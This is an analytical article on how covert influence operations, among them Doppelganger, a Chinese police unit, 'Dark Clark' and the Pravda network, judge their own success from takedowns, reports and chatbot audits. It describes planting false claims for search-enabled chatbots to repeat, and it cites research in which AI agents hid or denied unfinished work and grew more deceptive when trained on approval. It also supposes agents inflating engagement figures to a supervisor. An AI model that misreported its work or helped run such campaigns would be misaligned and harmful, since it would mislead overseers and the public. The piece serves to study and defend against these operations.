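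### Accounts that disappear together

The calculation assumes that each account survives or disappears independently of the others. But Meta takes down each network it finds "as a whole, rather than removing them piecemeal". Similarly, after the Justice Department exposed a Russian network of AI-run accounts, X suspended all the remaining accounts identified in the court documents. The same investigation had identified all of those accounts, so their removal is closer to one observation than to many.

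Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent observations a sample is worth:

effective sample = number of accounts / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of accounts in each cluster, and r measures how closely their outcomes match. At r = 0 the accounts are independent, and at r = 1 each cluster survives or disappears as a whole. The table assumes the contractor's accounts are in clusters of 20.

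| Value of r | What 100 accounts are worth | Accounts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 independent accounts | 100 |
| 0.1 | About 34 | 290 |
| 0.5 | About 10 | 1,050 |
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 |

Even 2,000 accounts is far fewer than 160,000 survey answers, but in the last row the contractor would need 100 separate clusters in each group and would lose about half of them. For comparison, Meta has counted 53 covert influence networks from Russia, the most common source, since it began public reporting in 2017.

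An operator who compares two approaches on only two networks can get a very misleading result. Suppose he tries each approach on a separate network of 100 accounts. The approaches are equally risky, and each network has a 50% chance of disappearing as a whole. Half the time, one network will disappear and the other will survive intact. An agent that treated the accounts as independent would then see 100 survivors against none and conclude that one approach was far safer, when the difference was due to chance.

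### Why did the account go?

When security products flagged the espionage group's malicious software, its agents had a clear signal that the software was the problem. An account takedown is a less clear signal, because the platform may have acted on the account's activity, its links to other accounts or a tip from outside. An agent that responds by rewriting its posts may be changing something that had nothing to do with the removal.

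The Social Design Agency, a contractor behind Doppelganger, seems to have made a mistake of this kind. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) names it as one of three Russian organisations that ran the operation under the direction of the Presidential Administration. Thousands of the agency's files leaked in 2024. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) describes minutes from a June 2024 meeting at which staff compared how their Facebook adverts were doing in different countries. Political adverts no longer got through in Germany, but some still did in France, Italy and Poland.

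The agency's staff had noticed a clear pattern of failing adverts but misunderstood the cause. They blamed a ban on political adverts, though the researchers know of no such ban in those countries.

Doppelganger also doesn't seem to have chosen where to advertise based on how many adverts survived. By late 2024, it was mainly targeting Germany, France and Israel and had moved away from Poland, according to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*. An agent that cared only about getting adverts through would have left Germany and stayed in Poland, unless enforcement had changed. The agency's client probably cared more about German opinion than about how many adverts survived. Meta's *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that hired groups are paid to continue for as long as the client's aims remain.

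Takedowns may have had more effect on how the agency used each platform. After nearly two years of removals, Doppelganger had largely stopped using several of its usual tactics on Meta's apps, including links to its fake news sites, though it still used them elsewhere. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who studied the leaked files, reported that the agency came to see X as the only mass platform it could still use. That conclusion is reasonable, given how slowly X responded to the accounts Meta had named. The agency could also learn this from takedowns with little data, because the difference between platforms was so large.

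### Surviving accounts may have no influence

A takedown reveals little about a network's audience, as two examples from the same report by Franklin and colleagues show. Meta removed 148 accounts and Pages from a network in Bangladesh and 150 from one in Croatia. About 3.4 million accounts followed the Bangladeshi Pages, compared with about 100 for the Croatian ones. An operator who counted only removals would rate the two campaigns as almost equal failures. Even the follower counts don't show whether either network persuaded anyone.

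A campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, shows the same problem from the operator's side. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning it. The model refused, but the user later asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI reports that, by the user's own assessment, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

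The takedowns were prompt and unwelcome feedback, but they were hard to learn from. OpenAI does not say how many accounts the campaign started with. The campaign lost about 80% of its accounts if it started with 250, but about 10% if it started with 2,000. The platforms may also have removed the accounts in a few large groups.

The posts OpenAI found still online had barely reached anyone. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, posts on X typically had no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views. An agent that treated staying online as success would have counted them all. OpenAI notes that its evidence was probably incomplete, so some of the removed posts may have done better. The only revision OpenAI could see was a new version of the campaign's hashtag in more natural Japanese, which looks like a language correction rather than a response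 to takedowns.

An agent that learns only from which accounts survive could end up running a harmless campaign. Suppose the contractor's first group of accounts posts recipes and the second argues against the water rule. If 60 of the recipe accounts and 40 of the political ones survive, the agent will switch to recipes. The Social Design Agency came close to this. According to its June 2024 minutes, non-political material still worked well on Facebook, and "our content is cats". Staff apparently saw the drawback, because the minutes also include a comment that they wouldn't be able to achieve much that way.

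By spring 2024, Doppelganger's operators had altered the text of some political adverts so heavily to avoid removal that Franklin and colleagues called them "barely legible". The researchers suggest that the operators may have wanted only to record that they had tried. Real users who saw the adverts called them Russian propaganda.

A campaign can also lose its accounts after its messages have reached people. Two days after the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023, Doppelganger began running adverts in France and Germany that falsely accused Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists. Bouchaud and colleagues found that the adverts ran for two to three days and reached more than 237,000 accounts. Removing the advertisers' accounts a week later would not have undone that exposure, though the exposure doesn't show that anyone believed the claim.

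Bouchaud and colleagues had records of more than 8,000 Doppelganger adverts that appeared on Facebook between August 2023 and October 2024, a period when Meta described its detection rate as very high. Both can be true, because Meta was counting attempts while the researchers could see only the adverts that got through. If Meta had blocked 95% of attempts, for example, 8,000 published adverts would mean 160,000 attempts. An operator might accept that failure rate if each attempt took little money and effort.

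### Losing visibility without losing the account

An agent can detect a takedown by checking the account once. But platforms can also leave an account up and show its posts to fewer people, which the agent has to infer from view counts. If these vary as much as in the earlier example of ordinary posting, the agent would need about 130 posts before the change and 130 after to detect that the platform had halved their reach.

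Even with 260 posts, the agent couldn't easily tell whether the platform had hidden its posts or readers had lost interest. If it learned only from whether an account survived, it would count the account as a success even when almost nobody could see it. This false positive lets platforms limit a campaign without producing a clear signal. But ordinary users face the same uncertainty if a platform reduces their reach by mistake.

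### Should platforms remove accounts at once?

A prompt takedown limits how many people an account can reach, but it also gives the operator a result soon after the behaviour that led to it. Suppose a fake account reaches 500 people a day. If the platform removes it after one day, it has reached people 500 times, compared with 15,000 if the platform waits 30 days. But an agent that gets results daily can revise its approach 30 times in a month, while one that gets them monthly can revise it only once. The agent with monthly results will also have changed many things in that time, so it will have more trouble working out which of them mattered.

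The benefit of removing accounts quickly depends on how easily the operator can replace them. If each new account immediately reached 500 people a day, daily removals wouldn't reduce the campaign's total reach. They would only make the campaign more expensive and give the agent much more feedback. But replacement accounts usually have to build an audience first. A network run by STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm, kept adding accounts as Meta's automated systems disabled them. When Meta removed the whole network, it included 510 Facebook accounts, but only about 500 accounts followed its Pages, according to Franklin and colleagues.

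Delaying a takedown to collect evidence is hardest to justify in fraud cases, where another victim may lose her savings within a few days. Waiting does less harm when a campaign has almost no audience. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement. But a post from a campaign that looks harmless may spread widely while the platform waits.

Researchers disagree about what years of rapid removals have done to Doppelganger. In May 2024, Franklin and colleagues at Meta argued that the pressure had made the operation worse, as the barely legible adverts suggest. The same month, Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, wrote that takedowns and sanctions had brought "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". They found that the operators had become better at hiding their activity and produced even more web links and adverts.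 Both could be right if the operators were making more but worse adverts. Meta has an interest in showing that its enforcement works, but it also has data on blocked attempts that outsiders lack.

Doppelganger's later history gives little sign that frequent feedback made it good at surviving. Its main campaign stopped on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same high-volume tactics it had used since late 2024, although Meta was still blocking most of its adverts. Its operators also started several smaller and more varied campaigns alongside it, and Meta concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". An AI agent might use the feedback more systematically than the agency's staff did, but Meta had not yet seen attackers make extensive use of agents that plan and adapt to feedback on their own.

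Platforms can also act at once and withhold their reasons. This makes it harder for the operator to work out why his accounts were removed, and doesn't leave them online for longer. Franklin and colleagues describe their work against Doppelganger only in outline, to avoid details that could "tip off malicious groups". Public reports can still give operators useful information. The Croatian network changed the names and profile pictures of its fake accounts after Gong, a Croatian campaign group, exposed part of it. The Social Design Agency's staff also tracked coverage of Doppelganger, partly to boast about it and probably also to learn what investigators had found. Secrecy also hurts people who lose their accounts by mistake, because they need to know the reason to appeal.

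No published experiment appears to have compared how quickly operators adapt when removals are prompt, delayed or unexplained. A platform running such an experiment would face the same statistical problem as the operators, because it would need many separate networks, not just many accounts.

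## What do the operators of real campaigns count as success?

The Social Design Agency had to satisfy a client as well as influence an audience. It could barely see how German or French voters reacted to Doppelganger's posts, but it would soon learn whether the officials paying for the operation liked its reports. Press coverage was useful mainly because the agency could show it to those officials.

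### A log of every comment

Thomas Rid described the agency's leaked files in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs. The agency set ambitious targets, including growth in support for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and kept spreadsheets of every comment its staff posted. The spreadsheets measured the staff's output, and the AfD's support was something the client wanted to change, but neither measure could show how much of any change came from the agency's work.

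The AfD's share of the vote doubled from 10.4% in Germany's 2021 federal election to 20.8% in 2025. An agency trying to raise that share could have reported success without posting anything. According to Rid, the Social Design Agency claimed credit for election results with no evidence that it had affected them. A client who sees a long list of comments next to a welcome election result may well assume that the comments caused the result.

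The agency also logged 163 press stories about itself as proof of impact. Its fake news sites drew some 800,000 views in ten months, or about 2,600 a day. The most popular tweet in the "Fish Food" operation had over 150,000 views, so the sites drew little more in ten months than five such tweets would. Some of the sites' visitors were presumably researchers and automated programs.

The 163 news stories were good evidence only that the operation had become famous. People who read a newspaper story about a forged website learn that it is fake, so if the agency wanted its articles to pass as real journalism, each story was closer to a failure than a success.

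Pamment and Tsurtsumia, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), studied more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and reached a view similar to Rid's. They found that some Western analyses had overestimated Doppelganger's impact, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended because the agency exploited them to strengthen its own position. Rid relied on the same leak, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources. The people who wrote the documents also had reasons to exaggerate their achievements and the alarm they had caused in the West.

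The public needs to know which websites are fake, but an operator can count each warning as a success. Investigators can reduce this problem by publishing audience figures with their findings. An operator would struggle to cite a story as evidence of impact if it reported that the fake site had 40 readers.

### The renewed budget as a success signal

A contractor that wants to stay in business has a fairly clear measure of success, which is whether the client renews the budget. Renewal is a valid measure of the contractor's income, but it is very weak evidence of persuasion. A contractor that learns from renewals will get better at writing reports, whether or not its campaigns improve.

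Suppose the mining company hires two contractors to campaign against the water rule and plans to keep whichever reports better results. Their campaigns are equally good, so honest reports would differ only by luck. If one contractor inflates its results by one standard deviation of the luck in a single report, it will win the renewal about 76% of the time. It will still win about 74% of the time if the honest contractor's campaign is better by a tenth of a standard deviation.

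After several rounds, the company will mostly be paying contractors that exaggerate. A contractor who sincerely overrates his own work has the same advantage as one who lies. The company could avoid the problem by measuring the results itself, but it would face the same difficulties in measuring persuasion as the contractor.

The leaked files are better evidence of what the Social Design Agency reported than of why its client kept paying. Russian officials may have known the figures were inflated, and they may have had superiors who wanted to hear that Russia was doing something about Western support for Ukraine. CREST's view that Russian operators keep investing because they believe their work is having an effect is plausible, but they could also keep investing because everyone in the chain benefits from reports of success.

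Clients often ask for results they can count. In an operation that OpenAI named "Trolling Stone", people in several countries defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A hired operator in Pakistan had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates. OpenAI concluded that the operation seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it. Most of the operation's comments appeared under articles it had also generated. An operator can meet such a daily target without reaching anyone in Argentina.

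A list of published articles would be stronger evidence if editors outside the operation had chosen each one, but operators can also pay for publication. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners published an investigation based on leaked documents from Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. According to Lautman, the investigators identified more than 60 operatives, who recruited journalists and paid local outlets to run stories, among other things. A client who received only a list of headlines couldn't tell which stories the network had paid for.

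Some operators produce their own evidence of success. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that attacked a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operation used ChatGPT to write critical comments about the game, and then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. It also used ChatGPT to write a performance review of the operation's own work.

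### What a Chinese police operator recorded

Some internal figures are unflattering. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose campaign against Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts, also had the model polish regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments.

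That is a success rate below 0.3%, even counting shares and comments as success. The rate of reaching real people was probably lower. The user described thousands of accounts, many of them fake or directed by the operation, and some of the shares and comments may have come from those.

It isn't clear whether the user meant the figure as an admission of failure. A superior could read "almost 150 widely shared posts" as an achievement if the 50,000 weren't next to it. The unit at least recorded both numbers, so a reader could work out the rate. The Social Design Agency gave no such total for its 163 press stories.

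The same user reported other results that are easier to check, because the unit was often trying to silence critics rather than persuade the public. The reports described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up. According to one report, the unit had got X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, by filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but it found that X had restricted the account.

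Operators can more easily see that a dissident has stopped posting than that someone has changed their mind. But the dissident might have stopped because of the harassment, a threat to his family or a new job. Some targets also didn't fall silent. At the end of November 2025, Hui's account was still active despite the restriction, and so was the account of Li Ying, the dissident known as "Teacher Li".

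Other entries described unfinished attempts as promising. In one, a Chinese security official wrote about an attempt to use forged American court papers to get a social media platform to remove an account. The operators had not completed it, but the official thought it showed potential. An agent that learned from entries like this would treat an unfinished attempt as a partial success.

### "Dark Clark" and its reports to superiors

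In the Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, accurate and false claims appeared side by side. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a front organisation, the Social Research Center. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material.

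The center presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. Its staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI identified more than 60 of the center's articles, many of them original research. A superior could therefore count real employees and publications, but those counts would not show that the center had damaged Ukraine's reputation, the operation's main aim.

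The operators' most striking claim was that they had posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. They said some schools had sent back photographs. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet did report such an event at a school. A Polish news report then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's professed supporters from Poland.

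Other claims did not hold up so well.

| What the operators reported | What outsiders found |
|---|---|
| Schools in Lima held events about Bandera | A Peruvian outlet reported one at a school |
| Peruvian and Polish media covered the events | OpenAI found matching stories, and a politician responded to one |
| They were behind a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs | Earlier investigators had linked the story to Politology |
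| They were behind graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires | Earlier investigators had linked this to Politology too |

The last two rows have at least two explanations. The operators may have belonged to Politology and could have deserved some of the credit, or they may have claimed another group's work. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both, but it found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. It warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value".

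A superior in Moscow could have made many of the same checks, since OpenAI relied partly on published articles. Those checks would have shown whether an event took place and whether a newspaper covered it, but not whether any Peruvian thought worse of Ukraine or whether the Polish politician would have said something similar about Bandera that month anyway.

Some of the operation's fakes drew official attention. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a supposed state water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial.

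A government's denial is better evidence of success than a like, because it takes some effort and comes from outside the operation. But whether a government denies a rumour depends on the stakes as well as the rumour's reach. It might deny a rumour about water during a period of unrest after only a few hundred people have heard it, and ignore a sillier one that has reached a million. The denial may also spread the story to people who would otherwise have missed it, or convince believers that it was false, and an operator who counts every denial as a success would not distinguish between these outcomes.

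Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught. When they asked an American company's model to write their reports to superiors, they gave that company a list of what they had done and what they thought had succeeded.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given an operation it had disrupted. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale lets investigators compare operations using evidence outsiders can see.

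| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up |
| 5 | A celebrity or other prominent figure amplifies it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

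The scale measures how far an operation's content spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. An operation could reach Category 5 because a famous singer repeated its claim to fans, even if none of them believed it. Another could persuade 300 people in a private group about the water rule and swing the council vote, yet stay in Category 1 because no one outside the group noticed.

It doesn't directly measure audience size either, as some of OpenAI's ratings show. "No Bell" was a Russia-linked operation that placed articles in African news outlets, many under the name of a scholar who appears not to exist. "Bogus Bylines" was the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark.

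| Operation | Category | Reason for the rating | Other signs of its audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | 2 | Comments on social media | Little engagement |
| "Fish Food" | Top of 3 | Wide spread across social media | The linked Rybar network's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers |
| "Trolling Stone" | Low end of 4 | Articles on Argentinian news sites | Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions |
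| "No Bell" | Low end of 4 | Articles on African news sites | One Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| "Dark Clark" | 5 | A politician's public response | Fact-checks and official denials |

"Trolling Stone" ranks above "Fish Food" because it reached news sites, although far more people probably saw posts from the Rybar network. This ranking is reasonable for an investigator who wants early warning, since a newspaper story can reach people who would never follow a Russian propaganda channel, but it would be a poor way for an operator to work out which campaign had more influence.

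A single event can also determine a campaign's rating. NPR reports that OpenAI considered the Peruvian campaign the widest-reaching it had found because a political figure responded to it publicly. That response counted for more than the number of people who read about the school events, which nobody appears to have measured.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations, and finds that the ones that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than the ones that rely on fake accounts. That may well be true, but if reach is measured by the ratings, part of the pattern follows from how the ratings are defined, because mainstream coverage puts an operation in at least Category 4.

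The ratings have risen over time. None of the first five operations that OpenAI described scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise doesn't establish that influence operations are becoming more effective, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It also could connect the Peruvian school events to Russia only because it had seen the operators' reports. Without those reports, the events would have looked like a local controversy and received no rating.

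AI may also make the higher categories easier to reach without making an operation more persuasive. Linvill thinks AI helped the Iranian operators write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago. The articles often drew few comments or reactions. If almost anyone can now produce an acceptable article for a small news site, placing one is weaker evidence of skill or influence than it was in 2020, when Nimmo designed the scale.

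A version of the scale for AI-enabled operations would therefore need to separate things that used to go together. It could record how many viewers the material probably had, how many of them were real people, and whether an editor chose to publish it or the site let anyone post. Daily Kos, an American news site, told NPR that one of the Iranian personas had posted in its community section, which staff don't review before publication. A post there is different from an article that a sceptical editor has read and accepted, but a client's report can list both as publications in Daily Kos.

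The scale would work even worse as a target for an AI agent than it does as a measure for investigators. An agent rewarded for each category it reached would learn to seek a reaction from one well-known person, because that would raise its score more than persuading any number of townspeople.

### Would an AI agent report more truthfully?

An AI agent in the contractor's place would have some advantages, since it needs no salary and has no career to protect. Its logs could record every post it made and every reaction it saw, so it would be harder to justify reporting the reactions without the total number of posts. If the client ran the agent directly, there would also be no contractor whose profit depended on getting the contract renewed.

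But agents already misreport simpler work. Smyth and colleagues found that when agents hadn't opened every file, they hid or denied it in most of their reports, even though no budget was at stake. Training agents to write reports that a client approves of could make the problem worse, because it would give them the same incentive as the Social Design Agency. El and Zou found that training models on an audience's approval made them more deceptive in most cases.

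Agents in a group could also learn from each other to inflate their results. Suppose 200 agents run the mining company's invented townspeople, and each reports how many real residents replied to it that week. One agent includes replies from its teammates, and the supervisor accepts the figure. If the other agents see this and start counting the same way, the campaign's reported engagement will rise quickly even though no more residents have replied, and the supervisor might conclude that the latest messages are working.

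The client could have a system that played no part in the campaign check its reports. That system could look up each claimed article, exclude replies by the operation's own accounts from the reply counts, and compare claims of credit with earlier news reports. These checks would probably have exposed the false claims in Dark Clark's reports. They would be much less useful for a claim of credit for the AfD's growth, where the growth is real and only the operation's part in it is in doubt.

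An honest agent would often have to report that it had made 50,000 posts and couldn't tell whether they had changed anyone's mind. A client who wanted to know whether the campaign worked could then stop it or pay for a proper test, but a client who had to justify the budget to his superiors might switch to an agent that reported better results.

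## Can a campaign get clearer feedback in another way?

An operator who can't tell whether a campaign changed anyone's mind can switch to a goal with a visible result, such as getting one critic's account removed. He can also compare methods of persuasion in paid surveys and use the most effective ones on people he can't survey, or test his messages on simulated people before any real person sees them.

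### Deceiving one person or company

The Chinese police unit that used ChatGPT to polish its reports often targeted individuals, and OpenAI could check some of the results from outside. The unit claimed to have created dozens of accounts on X imitating Hui Bo, a dissident whose real account the platform had restricted, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. When OpenAI searched for his name, his real account was not among the top results. An agent could repeat that search every hour to see whether its fakes still ranked above him.

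The search doesn't show how many people looked for Hui or whether a fake fooled them. Another of the unit's reports described a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported a wave of such posts in 2023. The operators could watch the posts spread but couldn't tell from them whether Jie felt intimidated.

An operator can just as easily check whether a real news outlet has published an article. OpenAI found 53 online articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, the apparently invented scholar in the "No Bell" operation. A South African newspaper credited him with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, whose library had no record of him. The operator could tell from each article that a news site had accepted it, but not whether any reader had believed it.

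Goals like these make influence and fraud hard to tell apart, because the operator succeeds by deceiving a particular person or company into acting. A scam network in OpenAI's report posed as the FBI's complaint center to collect fees. The Chinese unit claimed that its operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his statements broke the law. A third group, probably also in China, drafted emails offering US officials and policy analysts paid work from a consulting firm with a false identity. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had sent or answered these emails, but the operators would know as soon as a reply arrived.

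All three operators could get a fairly prompt answer from the person they approached, though only the scammer was after money. The quality of the feedback therefore depends more on the operation's goal than on whether it counts as fraud or influence. The possible defences are also similar. A platform that restores a wrongly restricted account undoes the operator's success, much as a bank does when it reverses a transfer.

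### Planting false claims in chatbots

An operator can run an even quicker test with a chatbot that searches the web. The operator publishes a false claim, asks the chatbot about it and reads the answer within seconds. The best-known suspected attempt at this is the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites that pose as news outlets. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, report in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* that the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false claims.

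An invented detail also makes it fairly clear what would have happened without the campaign. A Russian operation spread a claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing a river to escape the draft. There is no evidence for that figure. Claude repeated it in April 2026, citing a Pravda site, and almost certainly would not have done so if no one had made up the number and published it.

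Such a test needs few observations. Suppose a chatbot repeats a claim in 10% of its answers before a campaign and 30% afterwards. The variance at the average rate of 20% is 0.16, so by the same rule of thumb as for A/B tests, the operator needs

16 × 0.16 / 0.2² = 64

answers before the campaign and 64 after it. He could collect them in minutes.

A single answer can be misleading, however. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research group, asked a model from the French company Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes four kinds of answer, ranging from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia had captured the village. GDI says the capture never happened. An agent that asked only once could have recorded either a complete success or a complete failure.

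### Why audits of chatbots disagree

Researchers who audit chatbots ask much the same questions as an operator would, and their results range from 5% to about 70%. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had grouped answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

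Their own audit put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and the reported percentages imply that 14 of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but supported a false claim in only four.

Other researchers tested newer models. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) summarises a study he led at the think tank Demos on how five models handled material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation.

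| Audit | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Broad and narrow claims from the Pravda network | 5% supported the claims |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, put to Claude as typical users might ask | 15% repeated the claims |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims about current events | About 25% failed to debunk the claims clearly |
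| Miller, 2026 | Claims from the sanctioned organisation | 16.6% served its aim |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claims |

Much of the gap comes from which questions were asked and what counted as failure. GDI chose subjects that reliable outlets hadn't covered, and counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that in Miller's study, a further 30.9% of answers discussed the organisation's claims without warning about the source, and 52% rebutted them.

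Some of the samples are also very small. Marchl and colleagues describe a sharp decline in Claude's performance, but the 15% they report is three answers out of 20. Even if the answers were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%.

The main disagreement is over the cause. NewsGuard suspects "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that AI systems will absorb or retrieve their claims. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects with so little reliable coverage that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. The Pravda links in their audit appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. If the network had influenced chatbots more generally, its links should have appeared in answers to many kinds of question.

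An operator can benefit under either explanation by publishing a false story on a subject nobody else has covered. But choosing such a subject limits how many people he reaches. When NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery, every one rejected the premise. Russia had shelled the monastery, and reporters had covered the attack widely. Far fewer people are likely to ask about a small village like Volnoye.

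The share of answers that repeat a claim can therefore be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose 50 people ask a chatbot about an obscure claim, and it repeats the claim in 70% of its answers. Another 100,000 people ask about a better-known claim, which it repeats in 5% of its answers. The obscure claim reaches 35 people and the better-known one reaches 5,000. An agent that compared only the percentages would choose the obscure claim, and it couldn't easily correct the mistake, because only the chatbot's owner knows how many people asked about each claim.

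The agent also can't easily tell which website produced the answer. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the exclusion and for only one afterwards. Yet Claude agreed with the claim about as often, in 10 of the 34 answers before and 13 after. The sample is too small to show that the sites made no difference, but an operator who assumed his site had shaped an answer because the chatbot had read it could easily be wrong.

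Attempts to expose a campaign can also change the feedback its operator gets. Marc Faddoul, who runs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that news coverage of the Pravda network might push its sites higher in search results. Companies can correct individual answers too. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that its AI search summaries had got wrong, those questions no longer produced a summary. An operator who saw a claim disappear this way might conclude that the campaign had stopped working everywhere, even though Microsoft had changed only a few results.

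The Social Design Agency has apparently set targets for this kind of work. A leaked planning file, translated in the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, describes imitation encyclopedias for Germany and Armenia. For each, the agency planned to edit 100 articles a month and to "train" six AI platforms on them 500 times a month. The file doesn't explain what "training" involves, and outsiders haven't verified its claims. It includes targets for the agency's own activity but none for what the chatbots should answer afterwards, although the agency could check those answers in seconds.

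States can also influence chatbots without planting particular stories, because models learn from large amounts of published text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. This kind of influence gives much slower feedback than a web search. A government would have to wait for a company to train a new model and then separate the effect of its latest articles from that of everything else in the training data.

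### Learning persuasion from surveys

A survey experiment with random assignment can measure opinions directly and estimate what they would have been without the attempt to persuade. An operator could learn from paid participants which methods work, then use those methods on people whose opinions he can't observe, without needing feedback from each of them.

*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) discusses two large projects of this kind, both published in December 2025. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. When the researchers questioned people again a month later, about 36–42% of the initial effect remained.

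Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that models can learn to be more persuasive from measured changes in opinion. In one method, a second model was trained on earlier conversations to predict which of several possible replies would persuade a person most, and the chatbot sent that reply. Training models for persuasion increased their persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by as much as 27%.

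The amount of factual-sounding information in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In a *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues tested conversations with AI models about candidates in the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, with about 2,300 people, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on voters who favoured the other side were larger, at around 10 points.

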